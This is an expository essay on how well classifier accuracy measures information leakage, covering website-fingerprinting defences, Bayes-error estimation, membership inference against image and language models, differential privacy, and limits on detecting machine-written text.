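Li, Guo and Hopper (2018) object in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* that accuracy is "all-or-nothing". A classifier may narrow 100 sites down to three and then pick the wrong one, which counts as a failure even though the observer has learned a lot. They suggest that developers could also count it as a success when the right site is among the classifier's first few guesses.

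They also calculate how much the classifier's guesses can reveal at a given accuracy α. With n sites, the gap between the largest and smallest possible amounts is

(1 − α) log₂(n − 1) bits.

For 100 sites at 95% accuracy, the least and most information the guesses may carry differ by only 0.33 bit. At 5% accuracy they differ by 6.3 bits, with a range from 0.06 to 6.36 bits.

The upper figure describes a classifier that, for each true site, gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 95%. Anyone who noticed the pattern could translate the answers and be right 95% of the time, so 5% can't be the optimal accuracy. If it were, the ceiling for many equally likely values would limit the information to log₂(100 × 0.05), or 2.3 bits. But the formula covers only the guesses, so when a trained classifier scores 5%, the trace itself may still carry all 6.64 bits.

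### Estimating the information in a trace

Li and colleagues built a tool called WeFDE to measure the information in the trace itself rather than in a classifier's guesses. It starts from 3,043 *features*, which are numbers computed from a trace, such as the count of outgoing packets or the average gap between packets. For each site, the tool estimates how likely each value of a feature is by placing a small bell curve on every observed value and adding the curves up, a method called *kernel density estimation*. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior probability of each site, and takes the average drop in entropy as its estimate of the information.

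Kernel density estimation works badly with thousands of features, because the observed traces are too sparse to show which combinations are common. WeFDE therefore discards features that nearly duplicate others, keeps the 100 most informative ones and sorts them into groups of related features. It estimates a density for each group and multiplies the densities, which assumes that the groups are independent once the site is known.

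On undefended traffic from 100 sites, the most informative single feature, a rounded count of outgoing packets, carried 3.45 bits. Several categories of features each carried almost the maximum of 6.64 bits. Li and colleagues then applied five defences to traffic from 94 sites, where the maximum is 6.55 bits, and compared the estimates with the accuracy of a classifier that used the same features. The last column below gives the minimum optimal accuracy for each estimate, calculated by inverting the simple ceiling for many values, log₂(M × a).

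| Defence | Measured accuracy | Estimated information, bits | Optimal accuracy if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersequence, one version | 53.2% | about 5.6 | at least 52% |
| WTF-PAD | 34.0% | about 6.4 | at least 90% |
| Tamaraw, counts padded to multiples of 10 | 9.7% | 3.26 | at least 10% |
| BuFLO, at least 40 seconds | 9.4% | 5.57 | at least 51% |
| BuFLO, at least 60 seconds | 7.4% | 4.56 | at least 25% |

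Supersequence gives a group of sites the same longer trace, and WTF-PAD fills unusual gaps with dummy packets. BuFLO and Tamaraw send packets at a constant rate. BuFLO keeps sending for a minimum time, while Tamaraw pads the number of packets to a round figure. BuFLO with a 60-second minimum is the safest defence in the table when judged by accuracy, but it is worse than Tamaraw when judged by estimated information.

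For Tamaraw and Supersequence, the measured accuracy is close to the minimum that the estimate implies. For BuFLO and WTF-PAD, the two differ greatly. Either the classifier missed most of the available accuracy, or the estimates are too high.

The estimates may be unreliable because treating groups of features as independent when they are not counts the same evidence more than once. If two features always agree and point to the right one of two sites 75% of the time, together they carry 0.19 bit, but a calculation that treats them as independent gives 0.33 bit. WeFDE removes such near-perfect duplicates, but features that partly overlap can still end up in different groups. Li and colleagues checked their results by resampling the visits, and most of the estimates moved by a small fraction of a bit. However, resampling can't reveal an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction,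 because it measures only random variation.

In *DeepSE-WF*, Veicht, Renggli and Barradas (2022) ran another group's reimplementation of WeFDE on 500 visits to each of 100 sites. Its joint estimate was close to the maximum of 6.64 bits whether or not they applied a defence. One defence was CS-BuFLO, a variant of BuFLO that adapts its rate to the network. An estimate that high would mean that some classifier could identify almost every site through CS-BuFLO, yet the best of the six they later trained was right only 19% of the time. This low accuracy doesn't refute the estimate, since a better classifier might exist, but an estimator that gives almost the same result for every defence is little use for comparing them.

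Veicht and colleagues train a neural network to compute features from the traces, then estimate the information from the distances between traces in those features. Their estimate for CS-BuFLO is 2.46 bits, which may be too low. It is consistent with the 19% accuracy, which by Fano's inequality implies a minimum of almost 0.6 bit. Li and colleagues had rejected a different distance-based estimator because it found only about 2 bits in undefended traffic, which would limit accuracy to about 4%, when existing classifiers exceeded 90%. Veicht and colleagues use a version designed for categories such as sites, and take the highest estimate over several sets of features. They only conjecture that their estimator's errors behave as this procedure requires.

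Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) also had to change WeFDE before applying it to Dolos, the defence they present in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*. Dolos adds dummy packets chosen to mislead classifiers, and the choice depends on a secret that only the user has. Traces from different sites may still form clusters that are easy to separate, but an observer without the secret doesn't know which cluster belongs to which site. To represent that observer, Shan and colleagues pooled traces made with 80 secrets for each site before applying WeFDE.

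None of the 3,043 features then carried more than 1.7 bits, and features from a network trained on defended traces generally carried more than the hand-made ones. These figures are for single features and don't limit what the features reveal together. In the undefended traffic that Li and colleagues studied, no single feature carried more than 3.45 bits, but together the features carried nearly all the information.

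### How WTF-PAD lost its protection

WTF-PAD was attractive because it delays no real packets. Its designers tested it with four classifiers, and the best was 26% accurate. Li and colleagues reached 34% by giving one of the same classifiers more features. In 2018 a deep neural network called Deep Fingerprinting, which learns its own features from packet directions, reached 90%.

Shan and colleagues compared classifiers on the same collection of traces protected by the WTF-PAD defence. An older classifier, which labels a trace by its most similar examples, was right 13% of the time, while Deep Fingerprinting was right 90% of the time. With 4,500 visits to each of 100 sites, Veicht and colleagues' best network was 96.7% accurate, so by Fano's inequality those traces carried at least 6.2 of the possible 6.64 bits of information about which site was visited. According to Shan and colleagues,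 Tor stopped implementing WTF-PAD after the Deep Fingerprinting result.

Li and colleagues cite that result as confirmation of their estimate of 6.4 bits. The result agrees with their estimate, but it would agree with any estimate close to the maximum, and the reimplementation gave such estimates for strong defences as well as weak ones.

### Bounding every classifier with the nearest neighbour

In *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), Cherubin tried to end this contest between defences and classifiers by estimating the optimal error. He used the *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which gives each new trace the label of the most similar trace in its training data. This rule is crude, but Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that its error has a fixed relation to the optimal error when the training data are unlimited.

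The two-valued case shows why. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour of an output is so close that both have practically the same posterior p for C = 1. The classifier is wrong when the two have different values of C. This happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The optimal error e is the average of min(p, 1 − p). The function 2t(1 − t) is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average nearest-neighbour error, r, is at most 2e(1 − e). It can't be below e either. Solving for e gives

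e ≥ ½ [ 1 − √(1 − 2r) ].

Suppose the nearest-neighbour accuracy is 51%, so r = 0.49. Then √(1 − 0.98) = 0.141, and the optimal error is at least 0.429. A classifier at 51% is therefore compatible with an optimal accuracy of up to about 57%, which by itself allows up to 0.14 bit of information.

That ceiling is looser than it needs to be. To reach 57% every output must give a faint hint, whereas the ceiling of 0.14 bit assumes that a few outputs reveal everything, and the two can't both be true at this nearest-neighbour accuracy. A direct comparison does better. The binary entropy h(p) is never below 4p(1 − p), so the remaining uncertainty is at least 2r and

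I(C;X) ≤ 1 − 2r.

With r = 0.49, this is 0.02 bit. If the training data were unlimited, a nearest-neighbour score near chance would be strong evidence of near-independence.

Cover and Hart also give a version of the inequality for many values, which Cherubin applied to 90 visits to each of 100 pages. For WTF-PAD, he estimated a minimum error of 48.6%, which would mean that no classifier could be right more than 51.4% of the time. The later networks were right at least 90% of the time, but on other collections of traffic.

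His theorem is correct, but it applies only when visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the observer uses a fixed set of features, and the number of traces tends to infinity.

The limit on features matters because a defence can hide one kind of information and leave another exposed. Walkie-Talkie, for example, pads pairs of sites until their sequences of packet directions match. An observer who uses only directions can be right at most half the time, and Deep Fingerprinting scored 49.7%. According to Veicht and colleagues, a later network exceeded this limit by also using packet times, reaching up to 97%.

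Cherubin's estimates of the optimal error were higher for whole traces than for features computed from them, although the true optimal error can't be. The estimates from whole traces were too high because there were too few traces. In a long list of packet times and directions, most differences between two visits have nothing to do with the site, so the most similar trace often comes from another site. If D numbers describe a trace, one part of the estimate's error shrinks only as n^(−1/D) for n traces. With ten numbers, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many traces.

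Cherubin looked for signs of convergence instead. He checked that the estimated minimum error was always below the error of a real classifier with the same features, and that it levelled off as he added traces. Both checks can pass while the estimate is still too high. Veicht and colleagues later compared his estimator with a deep network, which made fewer errors than the estimated minimum for every defence that didn't send at a constant rate.

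Veicht and colleagues then applied the nearest-neighbour formula to features that networks had learned. One of the defences was a version of FRONT, which adds dummy packets at random, mostly near the start of a trace. Their estimate of the optimal error for this defence was 48% with 90 visits per site and 10% with 4,500. But a different network, Var-CNN, had an actual error of 6.4% on the larger collection, so 10% was not the minimum either. The researchers acknowledge that the formula can give a false lower bound with finite data, and call their result an estimate of the optimal error. They recommend trying several recent networks and keeping the lowest value.

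Estimates for Tamaraw and CS-BuFLO barely changed as the number of visits grew, and differed little between networks. This consistency makes them more believable but doesn't prove them correct.

### Sampling error

Even a given classifier's accuracy is uncertain, because the test uses a limited number of outputs. Suppose a two-way classifier is right on 500 of 1,000 new outputs. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 1.645 standard errors above the measured 50%, so true accuracies up to about 52.6% remain plausible. If the classifier were optimal, an accuracy of 52.6% would allow each output to carry up to about 0.05 bit of information about the class.

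A tester who wants to notice a small leak should work out the sample size in advance. Suppose that the true accuracy is 51%, that the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and that the test should detect the leak 80% of the time. The required number of trials is about

[ (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 / 0.01 ]² ≈ 15,500.

The number of trials needed to distinguish an accuracy from chance grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. Detecting an accuracy of 55% takes about 620 trials. The earlier limit of 0.001 bit required the best possible accuracy to be at most 50.05%, and distinguishing 50.05% from 50% takes more than six million trials.

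More trials narrow the estimated range of accuracy for the classifier being tested, but like the VC bound in the SCORE preprint, they do not show whether another classifier would do better.

### Outputs that never repeat

If there are enough possible outputs, no procedure can guarantee that the information left in them is small, even if it involves training many classifiers, estimating densities and comparing neighbours. The proof compares two systems that produce practically identical samples, although one leaks nothing and the other leaks everything.

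Both systems have N possible outputs and toss a fair coin to set C. The *independent system* ignores C and picks any of the N outputs with equal probability. The *list system* has a fixed list, drawn up at random beforehand, that marks exactly half of the outputs. It picks an output from the marked half when C = 1 and from the unmarked half when C = 0. The tester doesn't have the list.

The independent system's outputs carry 0 bits about C, while the list system's outputs carry exactly 1 bit, because anyone with the list can determine C from them without error.

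The tester collects n outputs, each labelled with its value of C. Suppose no output appears twice. The list was random, so no output was more likely to be marked than any other, and every selection of n different outputs is equally likely whatever the n labels are. The same is true of the independent system. Without repeats, then, samples from the two systems have the same distribution, and the labels look like coin tosses in both.

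Only a repeated output could help, because in the list system both copies would always have the same label. But repeats are rare when N is large. In the independent system, any two outputs match with probability 1/N. In the list system, two outputs come from the same half with probability ½, and if they do, they match with probability 2/N, so the overall probability of a match is also 1/N. A sample has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of at least one repeat is below n²/(2N) in either system.

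It follows that the probability of any given verdict differs between the two systems by at most

n²/(2N) + n²/(2N) = n²/N.

If N is a billion and n is 1,000, this difference is at most 0.001. Any test that passes the independent system at least 95% of the time therefore also passes the list system at least 94.9% of the time, averaged over all possible lists, so there must be some particular list that it passes at least that often. The test would then usually pass as safe a system whose outputs reveal C completely. This holds for every test that uses only the sample, including one that trains a neural network on half of it and measures accuracy on the rest.

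Real outputs easily have enough possible values. If a trace depends on 60 independent coin tosses, such as whether a short delay occurs at each of 60 points, there are about 10¹⁸ equally likely traces. A million labelled visits would then change the probability of any verdict by less than one in a million.

The argument doesn't show that real traffic behaves like the list system. Sites leave patterns in traces because their files have certain sizes and load in a certain order, and similar traces tend to come from the same site. An arbitrary list has no such pattern. An observer who had to learn from examples, and had no more of them than the tester, would also do no better than chance against it. The proof shows only that a sample can't rule out the list system, so the tester needs some other reason to reject it.

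The nearest-neighbour bound fails here when outputs don't repeat. The nearest neighbour of a new output then has an unrelated label, so the classifier scores about 50% and the formula indicates almost no leakage. This is consistent with Cover and Hart's theorem, because with far more samples than possible outputs, the nearest neighbour would be an exact copy and the accuracy would rise to 100%. However, there is no sign in the smaller sample that accuracy would rise with more data.

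András Antos, Luc Devroye and László Györfi proved a related result in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation* (1999), which Cherubin cites to explain why he had to check convergence by experiment. Some estimates of the optimal error converge to the true value as the sample grows, but none has a guaranteed rate of convergence that holds for every distribution. For any proposed rate, however slow, some distribution makes the estimate's average error exceed that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. The no-repeats argument fixes the sample size and then chooses a system with enough outputs to make the estimate fail, whereas Antos and colleagues construct a single distribution for which the error keeps exceeding the proposed rate as the sample grows.

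In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020), David McAllester and Karl Stratos prove a limit on certifying that information is large, which is different from the previous limit but easy to confuse with it. If a method gives a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution, then from n samples that bound can't be much larger than a multiple of log n.

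Their reasoning also relies on the absence of repeats. If two variables match in all 1,000 samples and no value appears twice, they might have infinitely many possible values and share unlimited information. But a source with only about a million equally likely values would often produce such a sample too. Its variables share just 20 bits, so no reliable lower bound based on the sample can be far above 20 bits.

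This is no obstacle for a concept with two values, since outputs can reveal at most 1 bit about it. If a classifier labels all 1,000 new outputs in a test correctly, Fano's inequality shows that the outputs carry nearly the whole bit, however many outputs are possible. For such a concept, a finite sample can therefore prove that a leak exists but can't, without further assumptions, prove that there is none.

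### Assumptions that restore a bound

The nearest-neighbour approach assumes smoothness, meaning that similar outputs have similar posteriors, which rules out the arbitrary list. Suppose a tester knows that the posteriors of an output and its nearest neighbour never differ by more than 0.005. The nearest-neighbour error is then within 0.005 of r, its value for unlimited data. If the classifier's accuracy is 51%, its error is 0.49, so r is at least 0.485 and the outputs carry at most 1 − 2 × 0.485 = 0.03 bit. Sampling error would add a little more. However, a sample without repeats can't establish the 0.005 limit.

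Other estimators depend on smoothness too. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (Yasaei Sekeh, Oselio and Hero, 2018) describes one that joins all the outputs with the shortest possible network of lines and counts the lines between outputs with different labels. For two equally likely values and unlimited data, the share of such lines equals the nearest-neighbour error and gives the same limits on the optimal error. This estimator would also fail on the list system, because about half of the lines would join different labels by chance. The paper also mentions a method that estimates the ratio of two densities and converges quickly if the densities are smooth enough.

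If there are few possible outputs, the tester needs neither smoothness nor a classifier, and can count how often each output occurs for each value of C. These counts give an estimate of the total variation distance, which limits the accuracy of every classifier. With N possible outputs and n samples for each of two values, the estimate is wrong by at most √(N/n) on average. For the generator that draws only a kennel, a lawn or a street, 30,000 pictures for each value of C bring the average error below 0.01.

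Tamaraw approximates this case by design. If packets leave at fixed intervals and the totals are round numbers, the observer learns only the two totals. This may be why the estimates for constant-rate defences settled so quickly. In practice, network delays add variation that the design leaves out, so an analysis of the ideal version can be wrong. An earlier method counts how many pages produce identical traffic. Cherubin applied it to Tamaraw's packet totals and obtained a minimum error of 91%, but an existing classifier had a lower error of 86.6%.

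Third, a tester who knows the distributions can calculate the optimal accuracy and the mutual information directly, as in the worked examples with dogs. Cherubin suggests this for ALPaCA, a defence that draws the sizes of a page's parts from distributions its operator chooses. The results are only as accurate as the model, which would also have to describe the network that carries the traffic.

A partial model may be enough. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, consider how much a recording of brain activity reveals about what a person saw. They regard the information in such high-dimensional data as infeasible to estimate without assumptions. Theirs is roughly that the evidence is the sum of a great many small and nearly independent contributions. In the limit, the optimal accuracy then determines the information exactly. If an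 ideal classifier has to tell two randomly chosen images apart, the relation is

average accuracy = Φ( √(I × ln 2) ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve and I is the information in bits about which of all possible images the person saw. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to 0.66 bit and 90% to 2.4 bits, while 51% corresponds to only 0.0009 bit. Zheng and Benjamini point out that Fano's inequality can be a vast underestimate in such problems. But their formula gives a small value near chance because the assumption excludes rare outputs that reveal everything, as well as arbitrary lists. The formula also needs the optimal accuracy, not that of a trained classifier.

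## Membership inference: near-chance accuracy with a few records exposed

If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. *Membership inference* is the attempt to determine whether a given record was in a trained model's training data. Developers also use it to check how private a model is, and a score near chance seems reassuring.

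In the usual test, half of the records come from the training data (the *members*) and half do not, so chance accuracy is 50%. C is membership, and X is the record together with the model's response to it. The record belongs in X because the attacker already has it. The information then splits into two parts:

I(C;X) = I(C; record) + I(C; response | record).

Only the second part comes from the model. The first part is zero if the tester randomly chooses which records to train on, but several studies of language models chose their records differently.

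### Two records in a hundred

Suppose a model reveals membership with certainty for 2% of the records and gives no information about the rest. An attacker can then reach at most 51% accuracy, and the outputs give an average of 0.02 bits of information per record. If the output for every record instead leaves the attacker 51% sure, the accuracy is the same but the average is only 0.0003 bits.

With a million test records, the attacker in the first case can be certain about 20,000 people, roughly 10,000 of whom were in the training data. In the second case, the attacker is never more than 51% sure about anyone. If a patient's record is exposed, the attacker learns the full bit of information about whether it was in the training data, even though the average across all records is low.

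Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, make the same objection with a smaller leak. Their Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both attacks have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but Carlini and colleagues call B practically useless and A exceptionally potent. If these are the best possible attacks, A reveals an average of 0.001 bit per user, about 1,400 times as much as B.

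### Counting members at a low false-positive rate

Carlini and colleagues recommend a measure common elsewhere in computer security. An attack gives each record a score and flags those above a threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of members it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members it flags. The tester sets the threshold high enough to make the false-positive rate very low, such as 0.1%, and reports the true-positive rate at that threshold.

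Many papers report the AUC instead, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. It is also an average, and much of it comes from thresholds that no attacker would use. For the two models with 51% accuracy, the measures compare as follows:

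| Measure | 2% of records exposed | Every record hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 51% | 51% |
| Information per record, bits | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| AUC | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Members found at 0.1% false positives | 2.1% | 0.10% |

The AUC hardly separates the two models, while the last row differs by a factor of twenty.

An attack can also reach a respectable accuracy without identifying any members. The simplest attack uses the model's *loss*, which is low when the model predicts a record well. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker answers "member" whenever the loss is below some threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a network trained to sort small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They used 25,000 of the photographs for training and kept another 25,000 as non-members.

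The attack was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely to be members, only 48% were. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. So the attack could reliably identify some non-members, which is usually less harmful than identifying members. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), most attacks that use one threshold for every record have this weakness. Mutual information doesn't reflect the difference in harm either, since it counts an exposed non-member the same as an exposed member.

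### A separate comparison for each record

A single threshold fails because some pictures are easier to classify than others. A network may classify a typical picture of a horse well without having trained on it, and classify an odd one badly even after training on it. The test should therefore compare the network's response to a picture with the responses of similar networks, some trained on that picture and some not.

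Carlini and colleagues built the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) on this idea. The attacker trains 256 *shadow models*, each on a random half of the available data, so that half of them train on any given picture. For each picture, the attacker collects each shadow model's confidence in the correct label and rescales it so that it roughly follows a bell curve. One curve describes the models that trained on the picture, and another describes those that didn't. The score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the target model's confidence, rescaled the same way.

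They ran earlier attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models for comparison:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for every picture | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate loss threshold for each picture | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
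| Guesses about unusual pictures only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The last column depends on very few false positives. With 25,000 non-members and ten repetitions of each attack, a false-positive rate of 0.001% means that two or three pictures were wrongly classified as members across all ten repetitions.

Of the four earlier attacks, the least accurate found the most members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. It guesses confidently only about the 10% of pictures that least resemble the others, so its accuracy can't be high. By Fano's inequality, its 53.5% accuracy shows that the model leaks at least 0.0035 bit per picture. But pictures flagged at the 0.1% false-positive rate are members 96% of the time, and knowing whether a picture was flagged provides 0.0086 bit on average. Reporting only the accuracy would therefore leave out more than half of the leak this attack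 demonstrated.

A weak classifier can score at chance even when a model's outputs leak information about its training data. In another experiment in the same paper, Carlini and colleagues trained a small language model with 20 passes over half a million Wikipedia sentences. The attack using a single loss threshold had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, but LiRA reached 65.6%, which means the model leaked at least 0.07 bit per sentence.

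Some records are also more exposed than others. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 pictures with random wrong labels to the training data, those pictures were much easier to detect than ordinary ones. A network can only give such a label confidently if it was trained on it, whereas it can often label an ordinary picture correctly without having trained on that picture. Low average attack accuracy on typical patients is therefore weak reassurance for a patient with an unusual record.

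### Language models

LiRA requires many training runs, and even one is expensive for a large language model, so most researchers used attacks that need only the target model's predictions. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried a range of these attacks in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The attacks did barely better than chance, as *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts.

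Other papers had reported an AUC of about 0.8. Many of them took non-members from text written after the model's training data ended. Such text mentions newer events and names, so the record alone partly reveals whether it is a member, and the first term of the sum above is no longer zero. *Excess Separability* concludes that the high scores came largely from how researchers had assembled the two sets.

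*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this by stopping partway through training. The members come from text the model has already seen, and the non-members from text it has yet to see. Three classifiers given only the text could not separate the two sets. As with any trained classifier, their failure alone wouldn't prove that the sets are alike, but the sets are alike by design if the training order is random.

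Existing attacks had limited success on this benchmark. In the most notable result, one attack on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters found members at 2.5 times the rate of random guessing, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The advantage shrank on larger models. *CheckMIABench* cautions that some subsets of the training data may still be exposed.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives some support to that caution. It uses open models with public training data, covers the later stages of training as well as the first, and matches members with non-members on three characteristics. The best attack had an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than any other type, a difference that an average over all types would hide.

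### Weak attacks or little memorisation

Near-chance scores could mean that the attacks are poor or that the models retain little about individual texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tried to separate the two explanations by running a strong attack that requires a lot of compute. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters each on web text, and used 128 of them as shadow models in most attacks.

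When each model was trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to its size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. At the best threshold, the lower AUC means an accuracy of at least 52.4%, and the higher one at least 61.2%. If a higher score is never weaker evidence of membership, those accuracies are at most 54.7% and 69.9%. So the earlier failure was partly due to poor attacks. But even among the 1,000 records that LiRA scored highest in one experiment, only 713 were members.

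Repeated passes through the training data raised the attack's AUC substantially. For a model with 140 million parameters and about 500,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and close to 1 after thirteen. In another experiment, with a smaller model and more texts, a second pass raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.744, which shows more leakage on average, but the attack found fewer members at the lowest false-positive rates, where individual members are identified with the most confidence.

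Hayes and colleagues also retrained one model 127 times on the same texts, changing only their random order. The AUC stayed close to 0.75. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct detections were of texts that the attack identified in only about half of the runs. They regard these detections as no better than coin flips and do not count them as reliable inference.

That conclusion seems too strong for someone who attacks a single model. If an attack flags a text in half of the models that trained on it and in 0.1% of those that didn't, a flag is 500 times as likely for a member. The coin flip describes whether the attack will catch the text, not whether a flag is right. However, 0.1% is an average over all non-members, and the rate for that text could be higher. The experiment doesn't show whether it is, because each text was used to train either all 127 models or none.

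The results also don't show how much a better attack could find. Hayes and colleagues describe LiRA's performance as an upper bound for weaker attacks that need less compute, but LiRA is only one trained attack. It reduces the model's response to a single loss and assumes that losses are normally distributed. The likelihood ratio is the most powerful possible test when the two assumed distributions are correct, but *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* points out that LiRA may fall short when the losses aren't normally distributed.

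*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that the choice of what to measure can matter. Its attack targets models that a developer has *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further on a smaller collection of text. The attack uses only the places where the model's first guess for the next word is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the correct word is usually still more probable there than it was before fine-tuning, and averaging over all the words dilutes this sign. The paper claims that a single comparison between the fine-tuned model and the original strongly separates text that was in the fine-tuning data from text that wasn't. This doesn't contradict the weak results for ordinary training, where the model trains on far more text and usually repeats each piece far fewer times.

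The case for little memorisation rests on that difference in scale and on duplicates. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) observes that repetition blurs exact membership. Suppose a news article appears on twenty websites and a developer's training data include ten of the copies. Adding or removing one copy hardly changes the model, so an attacker can't tell whether a particular copy was included, even if the model can recite the article. A chance-level score would then be correct about C, which concerns a single copy, but misleading about whether the model memorised the article, which is what a publisher would care about.

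Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates directly and found little. The AUC was 0.683 with the original data and 0.680 after they removed texts that began with the same long passage. But this removed only about 4% of the texts, and it would miss paraphrases and copies of an article with different opening lines.

The evidence so far suggests that after a single training pass through a large collection, the average leak that known attacks can detect is small, but it doesn't show that the leak is small for every text. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from many comparisons. Most methods did no better than simple baselines, but a notable number of results were clear outliers.

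The answer also changes if the question is about a whole collection. *Excess Separability* describes a method by Maini and colleagues that combines weak evidence from many texts to decide whether a model trained on all of them, and calls this a much easier problem. A publisher with thousands of articles may therefore learn something from evidence that would be useless for any single article.

### A limit on every posterior

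A developer can also limit the leak by design, without relying on attacks to measure it. *Differential privacy* requires a training method whose result is random, usually because it adds noise, and whose distribution changes little when one record enters or leaves the training data. In its pure form, with parameter ε, the requirement for every record and every event A is

P(model in A | record included) ≤ e^ε × P(model in A | record left out),

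and the same with "included" and "left out" exchanged.

Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on what an attacker can believe. Seeing the model multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most e^ε. If membership was equally likely either way, the odds started at 1, so

posterior ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

For ε = 0.1, the posterior must lie between 47.5% and 52.5%, so the best possible accuracy is at most 52.5%. The remaining uncertainty is at least h(0.525) = 0.9982 bit for every possible model and response, so the information is at most 0.0018 bit. If we knew only that accuracy couldn't exceed 52.5%, the information could be as high as 0.05 bit, almost 28 times as much.

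A limit on average accuracy still allows individual posteriors to reach 100%. Under that limit alone, a model could expose 5% of the records completely and reveal nothing about the others. The differential privacy guarantee limits every posterior, and therefore their average too, so a single response that made the attacker 90% sure would violate it, however rare that response was.

The guarantee covers each record separately, so an unusual patient gets the same protection as a typical one. It holds for any classifier and any amount of computing power. It also holds if the attacker knows all the other training records, although the starting odds then depend on that knowledge. If the attacker initially puts the probability of membership at one in a thousand, then with an ε of 0.1, access to the model can raise it to at most about 1.1 in a thousand.

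Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Under ε-differential privacy, the first can be at most e^ε times the second. With ε = 0.1 and 0.1% false positives, no attack can find more than 0.11% of the members. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of the members at 0.1% false positives. That is 84 times the false-positive rate, so apart from sampling error, no guarantee with ε below 4.4 could be true of that training method. An attack can disprove a claimed value of ε in this way, but when an attack fails, the claim still has to be proved from the training method itself.

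Carlini and colleagues attacked models trained with a standard private method, which limits each record's influence on every training step and then adds noise. Very small amounts of noise reduced the membership inference attack LiRA to chance, even though the provable ε was very large. At ε = 8, for instance, the guarantee allows an attacker who starts at 50% to become 99.97% confident that a record was in the training data, which is almost no protection. The models may have leaked far less than the proof allowed, or a better attack might have succeeded.

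Stronger privacy guarantees can make a model much less accurate. With the loosest limit on each record's influence, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at its own task was 84.0% without noise, 73.9% with a little noise and 36.9% with the most noise tested.

This kind of training also usually has a weaker guarantee, *approximate differential privacy*, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. If ε is zero, the guarantee only requires the two probabilities to differ by at most δ, which limits total variation distance and therefore the classifier's accuracy. A model that exposes each record with a 2% probability, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.02. With a million training records, that model would still expose about 20,000 people. To keep the expected number below one, δ would have to be less than one in a million.

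## Machine-written text: many samples and secret watermark keys

People who try to detect machine-written text face a problem like that of the publisher who combines weak evidence from many articles. Here X is the text, and C is 1 if a language model wrote it and 0 if a person did. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, so better imitation pushes detectors towards chance even if nobody tries to hide the source.

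### One text or many

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector. They measure performance by the AUROC, another name for the AUC of the previous section. If TV is the total variation distance between machine and human text, then

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − ½ TV².

The proof starts from the definition of TV as the largest difference in any event's probability between the two kinds of text. The detector flagging a text is one such event, so the true-positive rate is at most the false-positive rate plus TV. It also can't exceed 1. On a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, the highest possible curve therefore starts at height TV, rises with a slope of 1 until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The area above this curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below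 it is 1 − ½(1 − TV)², which equals the formula.

At TV = 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. For a school to catch 90% of machine-written essays while falsely accusing at most 1% of honest students, TV must be at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any detector, but to conclude that detection will become unreliable, Sadasivan and colleagues have to assume that more advanced models bring TV closer to zero. They find this intuitive but acknowledge that it is hard to analyse precisely, because estimating TV from a finite sample of text is extremely difficult.

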